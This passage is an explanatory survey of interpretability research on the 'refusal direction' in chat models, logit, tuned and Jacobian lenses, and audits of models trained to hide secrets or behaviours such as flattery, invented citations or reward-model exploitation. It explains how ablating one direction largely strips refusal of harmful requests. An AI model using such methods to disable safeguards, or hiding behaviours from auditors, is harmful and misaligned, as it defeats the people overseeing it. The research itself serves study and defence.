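The authors named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they allow that it may represent "harm" or "danger", or may not match any concept people have a word for. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and Wu (2025) later found that steering along a separate harmfulness direction changes whether a model treats an instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction mostly produces refusals without changing that judgement.

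Arditi and colleagues also warned that the finding might not hold for models they hadn't tested, especially larger models and companies' closed models. They used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way. They did not know how a model computes the direction from the words of a request or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal, which the circuit project had set out to explain. Later work has challenged the word "single" in their paper's title. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

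### What was already known

Almost every part of the method already existed. Removing a concept by removing a direction goes back at least to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which applied the idea to word embeddings, tables that give each word one fixed list of numbers. The researchers identified the part of the embedding space that carries gender and used it to place neutral words such as "nurse" at equal distances from "he" and "she", while keeping associations that belong to a word's definition, such as the one between "man" and "father". Word embeddings don't answer requests, so there was no behaviour to switch off, and they have no later layers that could rebuild what the researchers removed.

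Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extended erasure to every layer of a language model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They also proved that erasure succeeds, meaning that no linear classifier can tell two groups apart better than a constant guess, if and only if the groups have the same average. In the toy example above, ablation moves both averages to $(0, 1)$, so the condition holds. It may not hold exactly in a real model, because Arditi and colleagues reused one direction throughout and the averages may differ along others. Belrose and colleagues showed that several older methods could also meet the condition, and then found the method that meets it while changing the activations least. They used concept scrubbing to measure how much language models rely on parts of speech, and LEACE to reduce gender bias in BERT, but they didn't apply either to a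 behaviour that developers had deliberately trained into a chat model.

The studies that did look at safety training left out the removal test. Zou and colleagues came closest. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal inside Vicuna, its refusal rate for harmful instructions that included the nonsense string rose from 16% to 83%, while the share of benign instructions it followed fell only from 98% to 92%. These harmfulness experiments used one model and only strengthened refusal. In the same paper, they weakened refusal by adding a happiness direction to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 100%. But they didn't test whether a model could still refuse after a harmfulness or refusal direction was removed.

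People disputed how much credit this deserved. The April post at first had no section on related work, and a critic in the comments alleged that it repeated what Zou and colleagues had done. The team added the section the next day, and Arditi apologised for the omission but rejected the allegation. The public code for *Representation Engineering* included a demonstration in which a model stopped refusing. Arditi's team hadn't known about it, and according to Arditi it covered one prompt on one model. The complaint about credit was fair, but the charge of repetition doesn't fit the evidence, because a direction that stays in place while the model stops refusing can't be the one that controls whether it refuses.

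The phrase "refusal direction" was also already in use. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in January, examined how safety prompts work. These are instructions to behave responsibly that a developer places before the user's request. The experiments used eight open chat models and closely matched pairs of questions. For example, a harmless question about how to construct a sturdy bridge was paired with a harmful question that used the same verb. These pairs controlled for style better than Arditi and colleagues' collections did.

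Zheng and colleagues found that the models' activations separated harmful from harmless questions even without a safety prompt. Adding one hardly improved the separation, but it moved all the questions, including harmless ones, in a direction along which refusal became more likely. Zheng and colleagues estimated this direction by fitting a classifier to how often each model refused, and then adjusted the safety prompts to move harmful questions along it and harmless ones the opposite way. With the adjusted version of Llama 2's safety prompt, compliance with harmful questions on one benchmark fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. They changed only the input, and never removed the direction from the activations to see whether the models could refuse without it.

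Panickssery's work had intervened directly on refusal, but the evidence for its effect was either anecdotal or limited to multiple-choice answers. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from the requests themselves, erased it instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and showed in 13 models that this largely removed refusal of harmful requests while preserving most other abilities. No earlier study had combined these elements, though each was public by early 2024.

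Nanda's later comment suggests why experienced researchers had not rushed to do so. At the time, Nanda considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to a single direction, so didn't think the paper was very important. Nanda now considers that judgement wrong, and often meets people who mistakenly believe that the paper introduced steering vectors. Researchers who already expected the result would have expected to learn little from the experiment, even though it was quick to run. This is one supervisor's recollection, written after the paper had become well known, but it fits the order of events, since the team turned to the direction only after being disappointed by the circuit.

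### How far outside the large labs

The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Most of its seven authors were not company researchers. Arditi signed as independent, Obeso and Daniel Paleka were at ETH Zürich, Syed was at the University of Maryland, and Wes Gurnee was at MIT. Panickssery was at Anthropic and Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, although the paper lists no affiliation for Nanda.

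According to the paper's statement of contributions, Arditi made the central discovery and led the project. Obeso ran early experiments showing that adding a vector could bypass a model's refusals, and Arditi and Obeso together ran all the experiments in the paper. Syed ran early tests of different interventions and found the nonsense string for the Qwen experiment. Paleka helped check that the altered models still worked normally, and Gurnee advised on methods. The money came from two funders of AI safety research, the Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, and Florian Tramèr provided much of the computing.

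The people who did the experiments therefore worked outside the large labs, but the idea and the supervision came from people with closer ties to those labs. Panickssery proposed the refusal direction as a MATS participant under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, then mentored the first stage of Arditi and Obeso's project. Nanda supervised the second. Both stages ran through training programmes, which exist to bring newcomers together with researchers like these. According to the MATS website, a cohort lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley, and some participants stay on for another 6 to 12 months in London. Arditi had no employer's research agenda to follow, but had regular access to someone who already believed that most concepts are single directions.

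The team also depended on Meta, Google and the Chinese developers of Qwen and Yi, which had trained the 13 models and published their weights. Without those weights, nobody outside the companies could have read the models' activations or removed the refusal direction from them.

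## Experiments on how well the logit lens works

The logit lens works only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the unembedding. nostalgebraist's post applied it only to GPT-2.

In the toy model with the tokens "cat", "dog" and "car", a final state of $(3, 0)$ gave "cat" 95%. Suppose a middle layer already holds this answer, but rotated by 90 degrees, as $(0, 3)$, and the later layers rotate it back. The model still outputs "cat", but at the middle layer the lens gives "dog" 95%. A reader can't detect the mistake from the readout alone, because "dog" gets the same probability that "cat" should have had.

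Real layers do more than rotate, but *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of lenses, gives a similar explanation for why the logit lens often fails early in a model, which is that the states there are not yet in output coordinates. The obvious remedy is to multiply each state by a matrix that converts it to those coordinates before the unembedding. Researchers have used two methods to find such a matrix, and the resulting lenses show different things.

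### The tuned lens

In 2021, nostalgebraist reported that the lens extracted nothing useful from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. A modified version, which also ran the model's last layer before applying the unembedding, helped only partly.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, from a team led by Nora Belrose at EleutherAI, documented more failures in 2023. On a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, even the modified lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The lens also worked poorly on BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and on a small model from Meta's OPT family. In more than half of each model's layers, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next word.

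The team also found a less obvious fault, which was that the lens systematically favoured some tokens whatever the text. They averaged the probability that the lens gave to each token over a large sample of text. An early guess may be wrong in any single case, but if the guesses are unbiased, these averages should match the final layer's. In the GPT-Neo model, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the averages of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

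The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the rotated toy model, it would turn $(0, 3)$ back into $(3, 0)$. The list $b_\ell$ supplies what the skipped layers would add on average. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one. The team trained for 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in total.

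The main measure of the result was perplexity, which is how badly a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 means the prediction is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on all the model families tested, which included models with up to 20 billion parameters, and it removed most of the bias. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA.

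To check whether the lens relied on features that the model uses, the team found the directions that most influenced the lens's output and ablated them in the model. This tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too, which is reasonable evidence that the trained correction did not rely only on features that the model ignores. But the training target, the perplexity scores and this causal test all concern the model's output. A lens that predicted the answer from early clues, before the model had computed it, would score very well on the first two.

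### The Jacobian lens

The second refinement came from Anthropic. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. They also claim, more broadly, that models use these states as a kind of working memory, and they compare this to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. Wes Gurnee, who devised this version of the lens with Jack Lindsey, had earlier advised on methods for the refusal direction paper.

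A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how much the $i$th number of the final state changes, per unit, when the $j$th number of a middle state goes up very slightly. In the rotated toy model, the later layers turn $(x, y)$ into $(y, -x)$, so the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the middle state $(0, 3)$ by it gives $(3, 0)$, the state that produces "cat".

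In a real model these rates depend on the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the state in question and $t'$ is that position or any later one in the same text. The average runs over all such pairs of positions in 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The lens is then

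$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, this is the logit lens. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes the logit lens as treating the remaining layers as if they did nothing.

Averaging the rates over many texts mostly isolates what a state generally disposes the model to say. In a single text, the rates also reflect how the model uses that state there.

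Fitting the lens takes one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream and every sequence. A backward pass is the calculation used in training to trace an output back to its causes. For a model with 1,600 dimensions and 1,000 sequences, that is 1.6 million passes. But Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 sequences were enough to beat both older lenses on their tests. The method needs no labelled data, and once the matrices exist, reading a state takes only one extra matrix multiplication, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out.

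### Looking for unspoken steps

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. Each prompt should require a model to use a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets covered factual questions with several steps, arithmetic with several operations, multilingual prompts, typing errors, rhyming verse and associations. In one of the factual questions, the model has to get to "red" by way of "Mars", so a good lens should show "Mars". For each prompt, the team chose one position in the text where they expected to find the concept.

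A concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it ranks among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@$k$ is the share of concepts recovered. For example, if four concepts have best ranks of 1, 3, 40 and 2,000, then pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%. The team plotted this share against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

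On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for factual questions and associations, and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on verse and associations. For those sets, the team looked at a line break and a full stop, where the next token has little to do with the hidden concept.

These scores show that the concept is visible in a layer, but not that the model uses it, so the team ran two interventions. Each lens has a vector for every token, which is a row of $W_U$ in the logit lens and a row of $W_U J_\ell$ in the Jacobian lens. In the ablation test, they removed the hidden concept's vector and measured how much the output distribution changed. On the factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed it about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' vectors.

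The swap test exchanged a state's components along two concepts' vectors. If a state has a component of 3 along "Mars" and 0.5 along "Venus", and the two vectors are at right angles, the swap makes these 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. A swap succeeds if the model's top answer changes to the one that fits the new concept. In models of three sizes, swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the others. In a simpler experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping in another item put that item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

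Barez and colleagues see this as a practical difference between the methods, since the Jacobian lens supplies directions for steering, while the other two are mainly for reading. The comparison is limited because Anthropic's researchers wrote the prompts for testing their own method and chose hidden concepts that are single tokens, which suits any lens of this kind. They published the prompts and code, so others could check the comparison.

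### Why the best predictor showed the least

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how well each lens agreed with the model's own next-token distribution, the test on which the tuned lens had done best in 2023. The ranking reversed, with the tuned lens best at every depth and the Jacobian lens worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network.

An invented example shows how both rankings can hold. Let $x$ be how strongly "France" is present in a middle layer, with $x = 1$ when the text is about France and $x = 0$ otherwise. Suppose the later layers give "France" a logit of $x$. Suppose they also look up the capital, but only once $x$ passes 0.5, so "Paris" gets a logit of $4 \times \max(0, x - 0.5)$. When $x = 1$, "France" gets a logit of 1 and "Paris" gets 2.

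A lens trained to match the output learns what usually goes with $x = 1$, and so it gives "Paris" 2 and "France" 1 at the middle layer, before the model has looked up the capital. The Jacobian lens depends on what happens when $x$ rises very slightly. In texts that have nothing to do with France, a slight rise stays below the threshold and does nothing for "Paris". In texts about France, it raises the logit of "Paris" at a rate of 4. If one text in ten is about France, the average rate is 0.4 for "Paris" and 1 for "France", and the lens ranks "France" first. (If more than a quarter of the texts were about France, "Paris" would come first here too, which is one reason to average over varied text.)

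Sonnet 4.5 behaved like this on the question about Mars. From 38% of the way through the layers, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, and "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its list, below guesses at the answer. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the added vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. In these layers, the tuned lens predicted better because it had learned which tokens are likely in general. Part of the perplexity gain reported in 2023 may have come from the same source, though it was measured on other models.

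The logit lens did better in this comparison than its results on BLOOM and GPT-Neo would suggest. None of the three lenses showed anything meaningful in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Between about 38% and 58% of the depth, the Jacobian lens began to show hidden concepts, while the logit lens mostly gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". From about 62% to 92%, the logit lens increasingly showed the same concepts as the Jacobian lens, including "Mars" and "red". In the last few layers, all three gave the next token. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call the logit lens "very useful" in practice and prefer it to the tuned lens, which in their experience added nothing to the other two.

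On some prompts, the logit lens gave mostly noise at every depth, while the Jacobian lens indicated that the model had identified the input. Examples included the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and a face drawn in text characters. The team chose these prompts to illustrate the logit lens's failures, so they don't show how common such failures are.

### Replications outside Anthropic

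Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, who supervised the refusal direction project, to review the paper publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda agrees that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, but finds this much less interesting than the evidence for a working memory, which both lenses can detect.

Nanda suggests that the difference arises because a model's state holds information useful for later tokens as well as the next one. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", for example, it immediately retrieves "basketball", which is a poor guess for the next token but a good guess for some later one. The logit lens treats a state as a prediction of the next token, while the Jacobian lens also counts effects on every later position. Gurnee and colleagues had tried a version of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position, and Nanda reads their results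 as showing only a mild improvement over the logit lens. On that reading, most of the measured gain comes from counting later tokens rather than from correcting the coordinates.

However, Gurnee and colleagues say that even the restricted version looked better than the logit lens in the earlier layers, a qualification Nanda also gives. The pass@$k$ score would largely not show this advantage, because it uses the best rank at any layer, and a concept that appears early is usually still present in later layers, where the logit lens works.

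Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model, using 25 sequences of 128 tokens. A coding agent given the paper did this "pretty well", though Nanda recommends checking such work. Fitting the lens to a much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, took about an hour on eight high-end processors using four sequences.

The team had to write new prompts for Qwen, and results on the six sets were mixed. The multilingual and typing-error results replicated. Associations scored poorly, but Nanda counts them as a success. The test allowed only one correct answer, and related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones. Poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model.

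On the factual questions, swapping the hidden concept changed Qwen's answer a little, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may be similar, so that replacing one partly replaces the other even if the model never uses "France" as an intermediate step. Nanda thinks Anthropic's experiments rule this out for Claude, because in the layers where the reasoning should take place, swapping the hidden concept worked much better than swapping the answer. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy for Qwen. The replication supports the claim that the lens finds real and sometimes causal directions. Its support for the claim about multi-step reasoning is weaker than Nanda's summary, that the core claims replicated, might suggest.

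*The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, tested the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's published prompts, with lenses fitted to 23 layers of a model. The chapter used the same kind of score, on which 1 is perfect.

| Prompt set | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Factual questions with several steps | 0.530 | 0.262 |
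| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on every set, as it had in Anthropic's tests, but both lenses scored close to zero on the last two. A lens can show a hidden concept only if the model forms one, and smaller models may not plan rhymes or make these associations.

A self-described beginner outside the companies got the opposite result. On the two smallest versions of GPT-2, the logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in one and at 22 of 23 in the other. Fitting the Jacobian lens on five times as much text made no difference. The main score was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and Anthropic's researchers had also found the Jacobian lens worse on that measure. The Jacobian lens was also worse at ranking the tokens that came up to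 five places later, which is more surprising because taking later tokens into account is supposed to be its strength. The beginner didn't look for hidden concepts, and nostalgebraist found the logit lens on GPT-2, so that model may need less correction than most.

In the same experiment, the beginner set all but the largest 1% of the numbers in the Jacobian lens's matrix to zero, and the lens then had the better score at 7 of 11 layers. Over 60 prompts, however, it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can rank the right token highly without showing anything about the text.

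Models seem to differ in how much correction they need. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times. In one example, a model had to think of a sport without naming it, and wrote of "the heavy thud of a boot connecting with a sphere". At a middle layer, the Jacobian lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens gave punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly, and the Jacobian lens mainly made it stand out.

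### Use in audits

None of these experiments shows whether a lens helps someone who doesn't know what to look for. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, came closer to testing this by training models to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. A second followed an encoded instruction hidden in the prompt. A third answered as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) while denying that it knew the user's gender.

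The researchers then used a smaller model as an auditor. They told it what kind of secret to look for and had it guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model, with or without a list of the logit lens's top tokens from a middle layer. They used ordinary prompts, such as requests for a hint, and direct demands for the secret. With the direct demands they also tried prefilling, in which the auditor supplies the first words of the answer, such as "My secret is:", and the secret-keeping model continues. Scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. Scores for the instruction are ratings, out of 100, of how close the best of five guesses came.

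| Secret | Prompts | Exchange alone | With logit lens | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | ordinary | 42.1 | 84.0 | not tested |
| Word | direct | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Instruction | ordinary | 23.7 | 18.5 | not tested |
| Instruction | direct | 13.4 | 21.4 | 95.9 |
| Gender | ordinary | 51.8 | 68.2 | not tested |
| Gender | direct | 50.5 | 66.2 | 95.5 |

The lens helped in five of the six cases. It did best with the secret word on ordinary prompts. This case is nearly ideal for the lens because the secret is a single token and the model has to represent it internally to give a hint. When the auditor demands the word, the model can refuse without representing it, which leaves little for the lens to detect. Prefilling worked much better than the lens for the instruction and the gender, even though it needs no access to the model's internal states.

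In the one case where the lens lowered the score, the information was probably there in another form. Cywiński and colleagues compared the same middle states with the embedding table, which the model uses for its input, instead of the unembedding. This raised the score for the instruction on ordinary prompts to 48.8, compared with 18.5 for the logit lens. The auditor's score on hints fell from 42.1 to 19.4 when it received misleading tokens, which the lens had read from the original model with no secret word.

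The researchers also corrected an error that had inflated the lens's results. In an earlier draft, they had trained the word and gender models on little besides the secret. The models' activations were then always biased towards the secret, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective for the secret word. For the final version, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

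In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit them. An investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, without being told what kind of behaviour to expect. It made 16 attempts with each combination of model and tool.

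The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue. The logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, though several other tools that worked on internal states did help on the models that were easiest to audit.

The design of the lens tool may explain part of this. It covered 50 fixed prompts and a single layer, the 50th of 80, which is about the depth at which the logit lens was only starting to show hidden concepts in Sonnet 4.5. To shorten the output, Sheshadri and colleagues kept only positions where the lens's distribution differed greatly from the model's final one. That rule will catch a concept that the model suppresses before it answers, but also positions where the lens gives the wrong tokens, as in the rotated toy model. They did choose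 the cut-off by testing it on 12 of the models.

The behaviours are also hard to express in one token. "Gold" fully identifies a secret word, but no single token describes writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The Jacobian lens has the same limitation. When Claude considered blackmail in one test, the lens showed only "black", the first piece of the word. Gurnee and colleagues built an experimental lens for about 12,700 whole words. It showed "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

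In at least one audit, the Jacobian lens succeeded where the logit lens failed. Anthropic had earlier trained a model to exploit the biases of the automated judges used in training, and to hide this. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, the Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" on unrelated prompts, while the logit lens showed neither. Nanda was very impressed by this result, but warns that narrow training can make a model represent the subject of that training all the time, the same problem Cywiński and colleagues had to correct. Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be more useful for finding possible problems in a model, though with many false alarms, than for confirming them.

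## Experiments on whether refusal is a single direction

The claim that refusal is "a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, that no other direction would do the same, or that the direction represents refusal rather than something that usually accompanies it, such as danger. Arditi and colleagues had good evidence only for the first.

Later experiments support the original findings for refusals of harmful requests, but not for every kind of refusal. They also show that a model can have more than one refusal direction. Researchers still dispute what the original direction represents, though most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't represent harmfulness.

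### Controls with random directions

Pushing a model's activations hard enough in any direction might make it refuse, so steering experiments need a comparison with arbitrary directions. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, made that comparison in three models that accept images as well as text. They used 900 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying pictures, which models sometimes admit and sometimes answer with a guess. The team calculated a direction from a separate set of questions, as the difference between a model's average activation when it declined and when it answered, and added it during the test.

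The direction raised refusals in all 21 combinations of model and prompt wording, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. For comparison, the team tried a random direction of the same length, and a direction computed after shuffling the labels marking which questions the model had declined. Neither control raised refusals detectably, and the real direction produced 4.9 to 11.9 percentage points more refusals than they did. It didn't make the models refuse everything, since they declined none of 704 requests to describe a picture.

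The questions were all harmless, so this direction can't just represent harm. But the team made only one control direction of each type per model, tested the controls with only two of the seven prompt wordings, and never removed the real direction to see whether refusal depended on it.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions without using averages. They started from a random direction and adjusted it in small steps, as in training, but left the model unchanged. A direction scored well if adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and if ablating it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

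The search worked on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and the directions it found had fewer side effects than the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues had seen scores fall on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. With the directions from the search, scores fell 40% less on average, so part of the original drop probably came from an imprecise estimate of the direction rather than from the loss of refusal.

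The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they called cones. A cone contains every direction made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basis directions at right angles to each other. If the basis directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the graph. The researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was steeper in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones, whose residual streams have more room for separate directions.

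An invented example shows that many different directions can each control refusal. Suppose that a later layer adds up the two coordinates of an activation, and the model refuses when the total exceeds 3. A harmful request produces $(2, 2)$, with a total of 4. Ablating $(1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 2)$, and ablating $(0, 1)$ leaves $(2, 0)$. Either way the total drops to 2 and the model answers. A harmless request produces $(0.5, 0.5)$, and adding 3 along either direction brings its total to 4, so the model refuses. The two directions are at right angles, yet each passes both of the 2024 tests, as does every direction between them. For instance, ablating $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the harmful request's activation leaves $(0.32, -0.24)$, with a total of 0.08.

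This model has many refusal directions but only one mechanism for refusing, so a cone doesn't show that a model has several mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues had noticed that ablating one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. To get stronger evidence, they looked for directions that are representationally independent, meaning that ablating either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

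They found several such directions. Ablating any one of them reduced refusal much more than random vectors did, though each new direction tended to work less well than the one before. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating more of them together reduced refusal further, but ablating several differences in means from different layers did not.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence rules out a unique direction but gives weaker support for separate mechanisms, because independent inputs to one decision would look much like separate mechanisms in these experiments. In the invented example, ablating one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, yet both contribute to the same total. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct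 mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Faaiz Joad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Seven involve safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that treat the model as a person, need abilities it lacks, leave out necessary information, or have no determinate answer. For each kind, the team computed a difference in means from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer.

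They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions after each is scaled to length one. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The team gives these figures only for Gemma and calls scores of 0.4 to 0.6 typical, but only 18 of the 55 pairs fell in that range, while 26 scored higher and 11 lower. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous scored −0.06. Sampling error can't explain the differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind scored above 0.95. But two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles, so even a score of 0.5 means that two directions have a lot in common.

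Next, the team steered the models along each direction. It had chosen the 200 test prompts so that an unsteered model refused half of those it should refuse and half of those it should answer. With strong steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer, whichever direction the team used. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly for 10 of the 11 directions. The direction for incomplete requests raised the two rates only to 65% and 70% in Llama and left them at 50% and 47% in Qwen.

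The directions' effects also differed more when the steering was weaker. At 60% of full strength, Gemma refused between 47% and 100% of the prompts it should answer, depending on the direction. Joad and colleagues note that the near-identical results appear at high strength.

Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. The team ablated one direction, which they had derived from safety refusals, and measured how many requests the models still refused. These are some of the results:

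| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Needs abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Leaves out necessary information | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Raises safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Asks for help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Asks for hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

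In most non-safety categories, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests. Gemma's rate started at 100% because the team chose requests that it had refused. They reused those requests for Llama and Qwen, which may have refused fewer of them to begin with. The results also don't perfectly separate safety refusals from other refusals, since Llama still refused 43% of the requests in one safety category.

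In the invented example, two directions can likewise have the same effect under steering but different effects under ablation. Strong enough steering along either coordinate pushes the total past 3, but ablation can remove only the component already present along a direction. Suppose an incomplete request produces $(0.5, 4)$. Ablating $(1, 0)$ leaves a total of 4, so the model still refuses. A direction that can trigger every kind of refusal may therefore be necessary for only some of them.

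Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to give a similar explanation of their results. For each kind of refusal, they ranked 16,384 features of Gemma by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. This suggests that the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same features. The overlap may be weaker evidence than it seems, because features that hardly distinguish refusal could fill the lower ranks of such long lists. In a stricter test, steering along the average of only ten features for each kind of refusal again raised both refusal rates, which also supports a shared control.

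The team's other evidence for a shared core comes from ablating directions built from different kinds of request. They report in the main text that directions from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 70% to 87% of refusals, while most directions from a single kind removed far fewer. According to their appendix, those figures come from the best of several ways of choosing the prompts, and simple mixtures averaged 35% to 46%. In Qwen, two selections from the same collection of safety prompts gave directions that removed 87% and 12.5% of refusals. Because the results depend so much on the choice of prompts, a direction that fails to remove another kind of refusal is only weak evidence that the two kinds work differently.

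### What the direction represents

The 11 directions led the models to give different reasons for refusing. When the team asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady and steered it along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it said that it couldn't understand the question. Over 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals with the first direction cited its own limits, and 76% of those with the second cited an unclear request. The pattern was weaker in Llama, which most often gave safety reasons even with the first direction.

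The topics of the prompts could have caused these differences, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal. After they turned safety prompts into requests for abilities that the model lacks, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites produced the intended effect more weakly, and two did not produce it. The directions seem to carry some information about the reason for a refusal as well as a general push to refuse.

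Zhao and colleagues found that models store harmfulness separately from refusal. A chat program puts each request inside a template, which adds a few tokens between the user's last word and the model's answer. Arditi and colleagues had looked for the refusal direction at these tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the template with the last token of the request in one Qwen model and two Llama models.

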